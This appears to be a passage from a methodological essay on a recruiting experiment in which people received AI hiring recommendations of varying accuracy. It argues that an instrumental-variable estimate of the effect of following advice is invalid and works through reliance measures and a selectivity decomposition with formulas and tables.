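For a yes-or-no decision, there is an exact relationship between following advice and being right. Let F be 1 if the recruiter follows the recommendation and 0 if she overrides it. Let C be 1 if the recommendation is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let Y be 1 if her decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When she follows the AI, she is right whenever it is right. When she overrides it, she chooses the only other option, so she is right whenever it is wrong. Therefore:

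Y = FC + (1 − F)(1 − C)

Following a recommendation instead of overriding it changes Y from 0 to 1 if the recommendation is correct and from 1 to 0 if it is wrong. The effect of following each recommendation is therefore either +1 or −1, depending only on whether it is correct.

The results for the perfect AI fit this. C is always 1 there, so Y equals F, and the follow rate (84.9%) and accuracy (84.8%) were almost identical. This suggests that, at least in this arm, following meant matching a yes-or-no recommendation.

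Now consider an instrument that changes how often people follow one fixed AI, such as the invented reminder. Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct among the compliers, the decisions that the reminder switched. The average effect of following among them is:

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

In the reminder example, the AI was right in 12 of the 20 switched decisions, so p is 0.6 and the effect is 0.2, the same as the ratio estimate.

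For a fixed AI that satisfies the four conditions, the effect is negative only if the advice is wrong more often than right *in the decisions that the instrument switches*. This can happen even with a very accurate AI, but only if the instrument switches an unusual set of decisions. Recruiters overrode the 85% AI in 26 of every 100 decisions, and it was right in about 18 of those. If a reminder led them to follow it in a random selection of the 26, p would be about 0.7 and each switch would raise the chance of being right by about 0.4 on average. To lower accuracy, the reminder would have to switch mainly the 8 decisions where the AI was wrong. Recruiters overrode the 75% AI in about 47 of every 100 decisions, and it was right in about half of those, so switching a random selection would make almost no difference.

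These figures describe what would happen if recruiters kept the same AI and followed it more. Dell'Acqua's second set of estimates compares recruiters with different AIs, so C changes along with F and the ratio no longer has to equal 2p − 1 for either AI.

The relationship applies only to the share of correct decisions. On the 10-point score, switching a decision from wrong to right can add from 1 to 9 points, depending on how confident the recruiter is before and after the switch.

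A follow rate is also compatible with a wide range of human accuracy, even when the AI's accuracy is known. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define reliance as the share of recommendations that people follow. In their example, an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. People are always right if they override only its mistakes, but are right a third of the time if they override only correct recommendations. With the same AI and a follow rate of 90%, the range is 57% to 77%. Jakubik and colleagues print 43.3% to 77.7%, which looks like a slip, but their general point is correct.

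### Coding recruiters who have no AI

Dell'Acqua's first set of estimates, which uses all four arms, has a different problem. He sets "following" to 0 for every recruiter with no AI, as one would set "taking the pill" to 0 for patients who have no pills. But a recruiter without an AI still decides yes or no about every applicant, and many of those decisions match what an AI would have recommended.

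The perfect AI is the clearest example because it would have recommended the right decision every time. Recruiters with no AI were right 72.3% of the time, so they matched its unseen recommendations equally often. A follow rate of 0 implies that they overrode every recommendation, which would have made them wrong about every applicant.

This changes the estimate a great deal. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the follow rate as Dell'Acqua codes it gives 0.125 / 0.849 ≈ 0.15. Subtracting the agreement expected anyway from the follow rate before dividing gives 0.125 / (0.849 − 0.723) ≈ 1, which is what the effect of following a perfect AI has to be. The 0.15 is roughly the share of followed recommendations that recruiters would otherwise have gone against, after subtracting any movement away from the AI. The rest were decisions they would have got right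 without help.

The table shows the same calculation for the other two AIs. Their expected agreement is based on the recruiter who never looks at the advice, so it assumes that the recruiter's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The calculation for the perfect AI doesn't need this assumption.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Agreement expected without the AI | 61% | 66% | 72.3% |
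| Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Gain divided by follow rate | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gain divided by follow rate minus expected agreement | −0.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The ratio of −0.4 for the 75% AI is negative because, on these assumptions, recruiters with that AI were slightly more accurate but matched it less often than they would have by ignoring it. It does not mean that having the AI made them less accurate. The ratio is also very imprecise, because the gain in accuracy and the change in following are both small, and it would change considerably if the expected agreement were a few points different.

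Recruiters without an AI agree with each of the three AIs at a different rate, so no single number would be right for the no-AI arm. The published estimate of 0.102 is therefore not the average effect of changing a decision to match an AI. The coding of the no-AI arm does not affect the estimate of −0.041, which comes from comparing only the 75% and 85% AIs.

Dell'Acqua could replace the two assumed rates with measured ones. He has the decisions that recruiters made without an AI, and he could run both algorithms on the same CVs to see how often each one's recommendations match those decisions. This would show how far each AI moved recruiters towards or away from its recommendations overall, and might explain the strange follow rate for the 75% AI.

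### Other measures of reliance

Researchers still use the follow rate, which they often call the "agreement fraction". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which participants made 50 predictions with AI advice, reports it alongside measures that count only the cases where people and AI disagreed at first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, argues that alignment with the AI does not show how the advice influenced people's behaviour. There are several alternatives, but each has drawbacks.

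The most direct way to measure whether people follow advice is to ask for an answer before showing the advice and another afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the number of decisions that people switched to agree with the AI, divided by the number in which they initially disagreed with it. For the invented recruiter with 100 CVs, this is 12 / 35, or 34%, compared with an agreement fraction of 75%. For the recruiter who never looks at the advice, the switch fraction is 0 whichever AI she has. The measure does not count decisions in which people switched away from the AI's answer, such as the 2 in the 100-CV example.

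Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from what the person would have recommended alone. They argue that reliance has no meaning when the two recommendations match, because relying on the AI then can't be distinguished from relying on oneself. They also warn against judging people by this probability alone, because if the person and the AI were both guessing, every level of reliance would lead to equally bad decisions.

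Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step. However, asking for a first answer may change what people do next. A recruiter who has already committed to rejecting an applicant may be less willing to accept a recommendation to interview him. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some made a first prediction before seeing an AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ, which is reassuring, but they could still have relied on the AI to different degrees.

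People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In one of the colonoscopy datasets, doctors diagnosed 504 video clips and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed them again with an AI. A doctor who changed a diagnosis to match the AI might have changed it on a second viewing anyway. To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second viewing, researchers would need some doctors to diagnose the clips twice without advice.

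Counting only initial disagreements can reverse a comparison between AIs. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compares human-like decision aids with aids designed to be the opposite. Seeing the advice raised overall agreement more for the aids that were not human-like. But when people initially disagreed with an aid, they took its advice 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% if it was the opposite. These results can both be true because people have more chances to switch to an aid's advice when they disagree with it more often. For example, if they initially disagreed with the human-like aid in 20% of cases and with the other aid in 40%, agreement would rise by 8.6 percentage points for the human-like aid and 10.4 for the other.

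Even so, the switch fraction is not a clean way to compare AIs of different quality, because the disagreements differ. A recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, would find the 75% AI right in 53% of their disagreements and the 85% AI right in 68%. She might switch more often with the 85% AI just because it is right in more of their disagreements, without trusting it any more on a given CV.

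When people answer only once, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, researchers can estimate the AI's influence by comparing them with a control group that has no AI. Berger and colleagues did this for 4 of their datasets. For each case, they divided the difference in decisions between the two groups by the number of people in the control group who disagreed with the AI and so had room to move towards it. For the invented recruiter, this would give (75 − 65) / 35, or 29%. That is lower than her switch fraction because the 2 decisions that moved away from the AI cancel 2 of those that moved towards it. In the Dane County bail experiment, where showing the recommendation raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%, the same calculation gives about 19%.

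This method avoids asking for a first answer, but it shows only the net movement in a group, not which decisions changed. Berger and colleagues also set the rate to 0 for any case where people with advice had moved away from the AI. That makes the rate easy to interpret as acceptance of advice, but it would hide movement away from the AI, which might explain the low follow rate for the 75% AI. It can also exaggerate acceptance when few people judged each case, because chance movements towards the AI still count while those away from it become 0. In the hotel-review data, only five people judged each review without advice.

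When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a recruiter first estimates an applicant's maths score at 60, sees that the AI estimates 80, and settles on 65. The weight is 5 / 20, or 0.25. If the firm interviews only people who score above 70, she rejects the applicant at either estimate, so the other measures would not detect the advice's influence on her judgment.

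But the average weight can be misleading. A recruiter who always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's answer has the same average as one who ignores it three times out of four and accepts it completely the fourth time. The measure also requires a first answer, which has drawbacks, and is undefined when that answer equals the advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the switch fraction.

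## Is assignment to a better AI a valid instrument for following it?

Dell’Acqua concludes that following the 85% AI lowered accuracy, but he does not discuss the exclusion restriction or monotonicity. With the missing steps filled in, his argument runs:

- Chance decided which recruiters got the 85% AI and which got the 75% AI.
- Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often.
- Which AI a recruiter had affected her accuracy only through whether she followed it.
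- Having the 85% AI never made a recruiter follow less.
- Following the 85% AI and following the 75% AI are the same treatment.
- Recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate.
- Therefore, following the AI made recruiters less accurate in the decisions where they followed it only because they had the better one.

The 1-point drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). But even a large and certain drop would not establish the conclusion without the other premises.

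### Random assignment and the first stage

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters in batches, so he used sequential re-randomisation, redrawing the assignments as each batch arrived to keep the arms similar. The arms still differed a little. In the 85% arm, 69% of recruiters were women, compared with 78% in the 75% arm, and 73% reported considerable HR experience, compared with 65%. With about 45 people in each arm, each gap amounts to about four recruiters, which is no cause for concern.

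Excluding recruiters who failed the attention check could have undermined random assignment. If a better AI makes people less attentive, more of them should fail the check in the 85% arm, and the exclusion would remove the recruiters who had stopped paying attention. But the 19 failures were spread evenly, with 10 among the 91 recruiters who had an imperfect AI and 9 among the other 90, so the premise of random assignment holds up.

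The premise about following also holds. The first stage of 20.8 points is about 13 times its standard error, so the estimate avoids the instability of ratios with a denominator close to zero. Some of the 20.8 points may come from better recommendations rather than from any change in the recruiters, as with the recruiter who never looks at the AI. That affects how to interpret the first stage, but assignment still predicts following.

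### Using assignment to study something in between

Dell'Acqua randomised which AI people received but wants to know the effect of following its advice, so the remaining premises are needed. Following the advice lies between the assignment and the outcome, which makes it a *mediator*.

This approach has precedents in the evaluation of social programs, where researchers often know that a program worked and want to know which part was responsible. *Using Instrumental Variables Analysis to Learn More from Social Policy Experiments*, a paper from the research organisation MDRC, calls instrumental variables a promising way to find this out from randomised experiments, if certain conditions hold. Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, had already worked through the simplest case, in which researchers encourage people to do something and the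 encouragement can affect the outcome both directly and through what people do.

Assignment to a better AI is a valid instrument only under demanding conditions. Sobel (2008), in *Identification of Causal Parameters in Randomized Studies With Mediating Variables*, points out that researchers randomise only the assignment, so people select their own level of the mediator. He calls the assumptions Holland used to justify assignment as an instrument "overly strong and substantively implausible", and proposes weaker ones. *Mediation Analysis for Count and Zero-Inflated Count Data without Sequential Ignorability* (2016), on dental studies, rules out randomised assignment as an instrument where it can affect the outcome other than through the mediator.

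*On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) gives the example of an early childhood program that might raise children's later earnings partly by keeping them in school longer and partly by changing their personalities. A researcher who divided the gain in earnings by the extra years of school would attribute the whole gain to schooling.

For recruiters, the best defence of the exclusion restriction is that an AI can affect the result only through what the recruiter decides, because it cannot change how good an applicant is at maths. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) makes a similar assumption for doctors, that showing a doctor an algorithm's recommendation affects the patient only through the doctor's decision.

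That assumption is reasonable, but its mediator is the recruiter's *decision*, whereas following means that the decision matches the recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed, but recruiters in the two arms had different algorithms. When a recommendation changes, a recruiter can start or stop following it without changing her decision. She can also keep following it while her decision changes from wrong to right.

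### When the two AIs disagree

The table covers every possibility for one recruiter and one CV. Each entry is the change in accuracy from giving her the 85% AI instead of the 75% AI. A wrong decision that becomes right counts as +1, and a right decision that becomes wrong counts as −1.

| What the recruiter does | Both AIs right | Both AIs wrong | Only the 85% AI right | Only the 75% AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
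| Follows whichever AI she has | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Overrides whichever AI she has | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Follows only the 85% AI | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows only the 75% AI | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the choice of AI does not affect whether she follows its advice. The exclusion restriction therefore requires every entry in those rows to be 0. Monotonicity requires the bottom row to be empty.

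Where the AIs agree, the top two rows are 0 as required. Where they disagree, none of the entries fits the argument. If the recruiter would follow both AIs or neither, her accuracy changes even though her following does not. If she would follow only one, her following changes but her accuracy does not, because she makes the same decision with either AI.

The two AIs must disagree on at least 10 of every 100 CVs, because one is right about 10 more applicants than the other. If they never made a mistake about the same applicant, they would disagree on all the CVs that either got wrong, which is 25 + 15 = 40.

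The published averages contain a sign of the problem. Imbens and Rubin developed a way to estimate compliers' outcomes separately with and without the treatment, and the same reasoning gives the compliers' accuracy when they follow and when they override. It starts from how often recruiters followed the AI and were right, which for a yes-or-no decision is:

followed and right = (AI's accuracy + follow rate + recruiters' accuracy − 1) / 2

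People followed the AI and were right in 66.7 of every 100 decisions with the 85% AI and 51.8 with the 75% AI. If the four conditions held, the extra 14.9 would all come from compliers. Compliers account for 20.8 of every 100 decisions, so they would be right 72% of the time when they followed the AI.

Subtracting these figures from the recruiters' accuracy shows that they overrode the AI and were right in 7.8% of cases with the 85% AI and 23.7% with the 75% AI. The difference is 15.9 percentage points, so compliers would be right 76% of the time when they overrode the AI.

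The two percentages cannot both be correct. For any one recommendation, either following or overriding is right, but not both, so the percentages should add up to 100%, yet they add up to 148%. The excess of 48% is the 10-point difference in accuracy between the two AIs divided by the 20.8-point first stage. It does not depend on the recruiters' accuracy and would disappear only if the two AIs were equally accurate.

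### Time, descriptions and confidence

Besides receiving different recommendations, recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV. Whether this violates the exclusion restriction depends on how the treatment is defined.

If the treatment is following a single recommendation, the time a recruiter spends reading a CV does not affect accuracy separately from following. Reading for longer can change a yes-or-no decision, but that also changes whether the recruiter followed the recommendation.

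But Dell'Acqua's claim is about recruiters who follow *more often*, so the treatment is a recruiter's rate of following, and the exclusion restriction requires her accuracy to depend only on that rate. This is implausible because two recruiters can follow the same AI equally often while one rejects mainly its mistakes and the other rejects recommendations at random. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on a CV may be better at telling which recommendations are mistakes than one who spends 19 seconds.

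Comparing earlier and later CVs gives a little evidence on whether the extra time affected accuracy. Over the first 16 scored CVs, recruiters with the 75% AI spent 13.3 seconds longer on each than recruiters with the 85% AI and were 1.4 percentage points more accurate. Over the last 16, they spent 9.8 seconds longer and were 0.6 points more accurate. Both gaps shrank, as they would if the extra time improved accuracy. However, each of the underlying accuracy estimates has a standard error of about 2 points, so this could easily be a coincidence.

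Assignment could also affect accuracy through habits that recruiters formed while working with their AI. By the thirtieth CV, recruiters in the two arms had worked with different AIs on 25 earlier ones. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated exposure. Dell'Acqua avoided the worst version of this problem by giving each recruiter the same AI throughout, but his experiment therefore compares two histories of working with an AI, of which following its advice is only one part.

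The different descriptions are easier to defend. If recruiters followed the 85% AI more because they read that the firm was "very pleased" with its choices, the praise affected accuracy through following, as an instrument should. But recruiters also read that they should expect mistakes on close calls, and more of them from the 75% AI. That gives recruiters with the 75% AI a reason to check those CVs in particular, which would change which recommendations they override as well as how many.

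For the 10-point score, the exclusion restriction fails under either definition of the treatment. The score includes confidence, which can change even if the recruiter follows the same recommendations. By the earlier rough calculation, confidence accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.213-point drop. Following could have caused some of this, since people may feel surer of a decision when an AI shares it. But recruiters also reported their confidence on CVs where the choice of AI didn't affect whether they followed it, and it could have changed their confidence there too.

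### How much a direct effect matters

The *direct effect* of assignment is any effect on accuracy that does not go through following. The assignment effect then has two parts:

assignment effect = direct effect + (effect of following × first stage)

Dividing everything by the first stage gives:

ratio estimate = effect of following + (direct effect / first stage)

The last term is the bias. With a first stage of 0.208, a direct effect of 2 percentage points shifts the ratio by 0.02 / 0.208, or about 0.10, which is more than twice the size of the published estimate of −0.041. If following the advice had no effect on accuracy, a direct effect of −0.9 percentage points would produce the published estimate.

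The bias could go in either direction. Suppose the AIs disagree on 10 CVs in 100 and the 85% AI is right about all of them. Recruiters would follow either AI on 6 of these, override either AI on 1, and make the same decision regardless of the AI on the other 3. Better recommendations would then raise accuracy by 6 − 1 = 5 points through the first 7 CVs, without changing how often recruiters follow the advice on them. This would raise the ratio by 0.24, so the true effect of following would be −0.28, much worse than the published estimate.

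Less careful reading would have the opposite effect. If recruiters accepted a randomly chosen recommendation from the 75% AI instead of overriding it, their chance of being right would rise from 25% to 75%, an effect of 0.5. If the extra following in the 85% arm had the same effect, it would have raised accuracy by 0.5 × 20.8 = 10.4 points. Accuracy fell by about 1 point, so everything else that differed between the arms would have had to lower it by about 11 points.

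A fall of 11 points is smaller than the gain from choosing well which recommendations to follow. Recruiters with the 75% AI followed 53.1% of its recommendations and were right 75.4% of the time. If they had picked those recommendations at random, they would have been right 52% of the time, so losing half the advantage of choosing well would lower accuracy by 12 points. This does not show that recruiters with the 85% AI chose badly, but we cannot tell from the ratio whether following the AI was harmful, or was helpful but combined with worse choices.

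The formula also gives a rough correction to the estimate for the 10-point score. If 0.14 points of the drop came from changes in confidence unrelated to following, the estimate would shrink from −1.079 to −1.079 + (0.14 / 0.208), or about −0.41. Its standard error is 0.591.

### Recruiters who follow only the worse AI

Monotonicity seems plausible at first, because someone who reads that an AI is right 85% of the time should be at least as willing to accept a given recommendation as someone who reads 75%. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, a more precise machine makes people surer of what its signal implies and so more likely to accept it without further work.

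This reasoning compares two recruiters who see the *same* recommendation, but the two AIs can disagree. Suppose the 75% AI recommends rejecting a good applicant and the 85% AI recommends an interview. A recruiter who would reject the applicant regardless counts as following the worse AI and overriding the better one. The literature calls such cases *defiers*, although this recruiter isn't reacting against the AI and may never have read its recommendation.

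In the earlier example of 10 CVs on which only the 85% AI is right, the recruiter who never looks at the AI counts as a complier on about 7 and a defier on about 3. If the two AIs disagree on 20 CVs, with the 85% AI right on about 15 and the 75% AI right on about 5, the recruiter counts as a complier on about 12 and a defier on about 8. The recruiter shows good judgment on some of those 8, because they agree with the worse AI when it is right.

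Cases like these change the first stage but not accuracy. A different kind of defier would be a bigger problem because her accuracy would change too. Suppose both AIs correctly recommend an interview for someone whose CV looks weak at first glance. A recruiter who distrusts the 75% AI reads the CV for 30 seconds, finds evidence that the applicant is good at maths, and follows the recommendation. With the 85% AI, she only glances at the CV, trusts her first impression and overrides the recommendation. The better AI has led her to reject correct advice that she would have followed from the worse one.

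It would not take many such decisions to reverse the estimate. The counts below are invented, but they fit the published averages to within rounding:

| Decisions in which following changes | Number in 100 | Change in following | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs disagree; recruiter's unchanged decision matches only the 85% AI | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| AIs agree and are right; recruiter follows only the 85% AI | 9 | +9 | +9 |
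| AIs agree and are wrong; recruiter follows only the 85% AI | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| AIs agree and are right; recruiter follows only the 75% AI | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 29 | +21 | −1 |

The ratio is −1/21, or about −0.05, as in the experiment. But following was a good idea on average. Having the better AI led recruiters to accept 15 recommendations that the AIs agreed on, and 9 of those were right. It also led them to override 4 recommendations that they should have followed.

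If we remove the 4 defiers and 4 of the 9 helpful switches, the totals for following and accuracy stay the same. Monotonicity then holds, and the remaining switches help in 5 cases and hurt in 6, as we would expect under Dell'Acqua's interpretation. The published averages fit the versions with and without defiers equally well.

### Is "following" one treatment?

An ordinary drug trial assumes that everyone who takes the pill takes the same pill. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, call this the no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* gives liver transplants as an example where it can fail, because livers differ in quality, which may affect the outcome.

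Suppose a hospital that receives better livers also persuades more patients to have a transplant. If a researcher divided the improvement in survival by the increase in transplants, the result would overstate the benefit of the extra transplants, because patients who would have had a transplant anyway also received better livers.

Following an AI varies much more than this. Following a correct recommendation raises accuracy and following a wrong one lowers it, so "following the AI" combines two treatments with opposite effects, in proportions that depend on which AI the recruiter has.

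VanderWeele and Hernán describe settings in which researchers can ignore multiple versions of a treatment and still reach correct conclusions. They also show how to estimate the effect of one version compared with another, which may be closer to what a firm wants to know. But if following the AI were a single treatment with a single effect, comparing each AI with no AI should give about the same ratio. The ratios calculated earlier were 0.06 for the 75% AI, 0.03 for the 85% AI and 0.15 for the perfect AI. The last two differ by more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

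These differences matter for the published estimate of 0.102, which combines all the arms. Dell'Acqua does not say exactly how he combined them, but he almost certainly used the three AI arms as separate instruments. That method gives the slope calculated earlier, 0.104, and for the 10-point score it gives 0.61, close to the published 0.600. If he had only distinguished recruiters with any AI from those with none, the first estimate would be the average gain of 5.9 points divided by the average follow rate of 70.6%, or 0.084, and the estimate for the 10-point score would be 0.53.

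Imbens and Angrist show that the standard estimator is then a weighted average of local effects. Arranging the arms by how often recruiters followed the AI makes it possible to see what went into the average:

| Step | Change in following (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI to 75% AI | +53.1 | +3.1 | 0.06 | 66% |
| 75% AI to 85% AI | +20.8 | −1.0 | −0.05 | 26% |
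| 85% AI to perfect AI | +11.0 | +10.4 | 0.95 | 8% |

The step from the 85% AI to the perfect AI has only 8% of the weight but supplies about three quarters of the 0.104.

Different ratios alone do not show that an instrument is invalid, because each step can have different compliers. But that is an unlikely explanation for a ratio of 0.95, which would mean that almost every extra recommendation recruiters followed turned a wrong decision into a right one. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed about 7 wrong recommendations in every 100 decisions. If they had followed a perfect AI on the same CVs, they would have been right in all 7 cases without following any more often. Better recommendations could therefore explain up to 7 of the 10.4 points.

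### Extending the estimate to full following

The estimate also makes a prediction that can be compared with a known answer. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it in 73.9% of decisions and were right in 74.4%. If each extra followed recommendation changed the chance of being right by −0.041, following the remaining 26.1% would bring accuracy to:

74.4% − (0.041 × 26.1) ≈ 73.3%

But someone who follows every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI, so the true figure is 85%, nearly 12 points above the prediction. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about +0.11, gives a prediction of only 77%. A prediction of 85% would require an average effect of about +0.41.

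In a yes-or-no decision, recruiters who overrode every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI would be right only 15% of the time. The same slope implies that their accuracy would rise to about 77% if they stopped following the AI, an even worse prediction than in the other direction.

The wrong prediction does not prove that the instrument is invalid, because an average for compliers is not supposed to apply to other decisions. In the reminder example, every condition held, but the ratio of 0.2 would also have given a wrong prediction for full following.

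*On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* shows that an instrumental-variable estimator can correctly separate direct from indirect effects if those effects are constant. That result can't rescue the argument here, because the effects vary widely. The estimate also doesn't show whether recruiters should follow the 85% AI less, since most of the recommendations they overrode were correct.

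### Relaxing the exclusion restriction

A researcher who doubts the exclusion restriction may still be able to learn something from the estimate. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) presents methods for drawing conclusions when the restriction may hold only approximately, and applies them to retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling.

In the simplest version, the researcher chooses a range for the direct effect, calculates a confidence interval for each value in the range, and reports an interval wide enough to include them all. For the share of correct decisions in the recruiter experiment, this gives:

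| Direct effect allowed (percentage points) | 95% interval for the effect of following |
|---|---|
| None | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Between −2 and +2 | −0.29 to +0.21 |
| Between −5 and +5 | −0.43 to +0.35 |
| Between −10 and +10 | −0.67 to +0.59 |

Even the widest range is reasonable. If the AIs disagree on only 10 CVs in 100, the change in recommendations can raise or lower accuracy by up to 10 points even when people follow the AI equally often. The table still assumes monotonicity.

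Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) suggest estimating the direct effect in a group where the instrument does not change the treatment, then using that estimate, rather than a guess, in the method of Conley and colleagues. For the recruiters, this might mean finding a type of applicant for whom they followed both AIs equally often. Any difference in accuracy on those CVs could not come from a difference in the rate of following. But the direct effect depends on where the AIs disagree, which may vary a lot between types of applicant, so an estimate from one type might not apply to the rest.

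Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, describes a method that allows for a direct effect by comparing groups of people. Suppose the direct effect is the same for experienced and inexperienced recruiters, and so is the effect of following, but having the better AI changes following by different amounts in the two groups. Subtracting one group from the other removes the direct effect:

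effect of following = (difference in assignment effects) / (difference in first stages)

Compared with the 75% AI, the 85% AI lowered accuracy by 2.1 points among recruiters with considerable HR experience and raised it by 2.1 points among the rest, a difference of −4.2 points. Dell'Acqua does not report how often each group followed the AI's advice. If the first stage was 6 points smaller among experienced recruiters, the estimated effect of following would be −4.2 / −6 = +0.7. If it was 6 points larger, the estimate would be −0.7. Either way, it would be extremely noisy.

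The method also requires that the effects do not depend on experience. This assumption is probably wrong here, though Small provides a sensitivity analysis for such cases. Dell’Acqua argues that experienced recruiters are more likely to add something useful when they depart from an AI's advice. If so, following the advice would affect experienced and inexperienced recruiters differently.

The most useful reanalysis would be for Dell'Acqua to repeat the comparison using only the CVs on which the two AIs made the same recommendation, which must make up between 60% and 90% of the total. On these CVs, a recruiter who follows the advice whichever AI she has would be equally accurate with both, and so would one who overrides it whichever AI she has. For a single yes-or-no decision, that removes the violation of the exclusion restriction. The result would still depend on monotonicity, and the 10-point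 score would still include confidence, but it would estimate the effect of following the advice.

Without such an analysis, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of assigning recruiters a better AI. Giving them the 85% AI instead of the 75% AI made them agree with its recommendations much more often, but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

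## How well people choose which advice to follow

Recruiters with the 85% AI received better advice and followed it more often, which should have made them more accurate. A person who follows some recommendations and overrides others also does better if the ones she follows are mostly correct. For yes-or-no decisions, recruiters with the 85% AI can only have lost the expected gain by benefiting less from choosing which recommendations to follow.

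*Selectivity* measures how well people choose which advice to follow. It is the share of correct recommendations a person follows minus the share of wrong ones she follows. Someone who follows 80% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones has a selectivity of 50 points. Selectivity is 0 for anyone who follows every recommendation, overrides every recommendation or decides by tossing a coin, and 100 for someone who follows every correct recommendation and no wrong ones.

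### Splitting accuracy into two parts

The earlier formula for a yes-or-no decision, Y = FC + (1 − F)(1 − C), multiplies out to Y = 1 − F − C + 2FC. Over many decisions, the average of F is the follow rate, f, and the average of C is the advice quality, c. The average of FC is the share of decisions in which the recruiter follows the AI and the AI is right. If she chose what to follow at random, this would be f times c. Otherwise it differs from fc by the covariance of F and C, which is positive when she follows correct recommendations more often than wrong ones. Therefore:

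accuracy = 1 − f − c + 2fc + 2Cov(F, C)

Everything before the covariance is the accuracy of someone who follows the same share of recommendations but picks them at random. This is the rate-and-quality part. The rest is the selectivity part, because:

Cov(F, C) = c(1 − c) × selectivity

Selectivity adds less accuracy when the AI is better, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Ten points of selectivity add 3.75 points of accuracy when the AI is 75% accurate, 2.55 when it is 85% accurate, and nothing when it is perfect.

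*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting to separate how often people follow AI advice from how well they choose which advice to follow. In its example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. If she picks the 7 at random, she is right 58% of the time on average. If she picks the 7 correct ones, her selectivity is 100 points, which adds 42 points to her accuracy and makes her right every time. If she follows all 3 mistakes and only 4 correct recommendations, her selectivity is −43 points and her accuracy is 40%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often.

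Under the formula, each extra percentage point of following also changes accuracy by 2c − 1 points if selectivity stays the same. This change is 0.7 points for the 85% AI and positive for any AI that is right more than half the time, so following such an AI more often can lower accuracy only if selectivity falls.

However, selectivity cannot stay the same indefinitely. Someone who follows 95% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 85% of the time must follow at least two thirds of its mistakes, so her selectivity is at most 33 percentage points.

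### The recruiters' selectivity

The table applies the formula to the two imperfect AIs. Dell'Acqua does not report selectivity, so these figures are calculated from his published averages, which are rounded and adjusted for differences between CVs and recruiters.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 53.1% | 73.9% | +20.8 |
| Rate-and-quality part of accuracy | 51.5 | 66.7 | +15.2 |
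| Selectivity part of accuracy | 23.9 | 7.7 | −16.2 |
| Accuracy | 75.4% | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| Correct recommendations followed | 69% | 78% | +9 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 5% | 48% | +43 |
| Selectivity | 64 | 30 | −34 |

Better advice and more following should have raised accuracy by about 15 points. Most of that gain depends on more following, because better advice adds little accuracy when people follow barely half of it. If recruiters had received the better recommendations but still followed only 53.1% of them, the rate-and-quality part would have risen by 0.6 points.

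The selectivity part fell by about 16 points, which cancelled the gain. Nearly half of this fall would have happened even if recruiters had been just as selective, because the 85% AI made fewer mistakes for them to catch. If selectivity had stayed at 64 points, the selectivity part would have fallen from 23.9 to 16.2, and recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right about 83% of the time. The other 8.5 points of the fall came from lower selectivity.

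Dell'Acqua gives the accuracy of each AI only approximately, and does not report it separately for the 32 scored CVs. One mistake more or fewer among those CVs would change an AI's accuracy by 3 points:

| | AI mistakes in 32 CVs | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% AI | 9 | 70% | 10% | 59 |
| | 8 | 69% | 5% | 64 |
| | 7 | 68% | −1% | 69 |
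| 85% AI | 6 | 80% | 49% | 31 |
| | 5 | 79% | 48% | 30 |
| | 4 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

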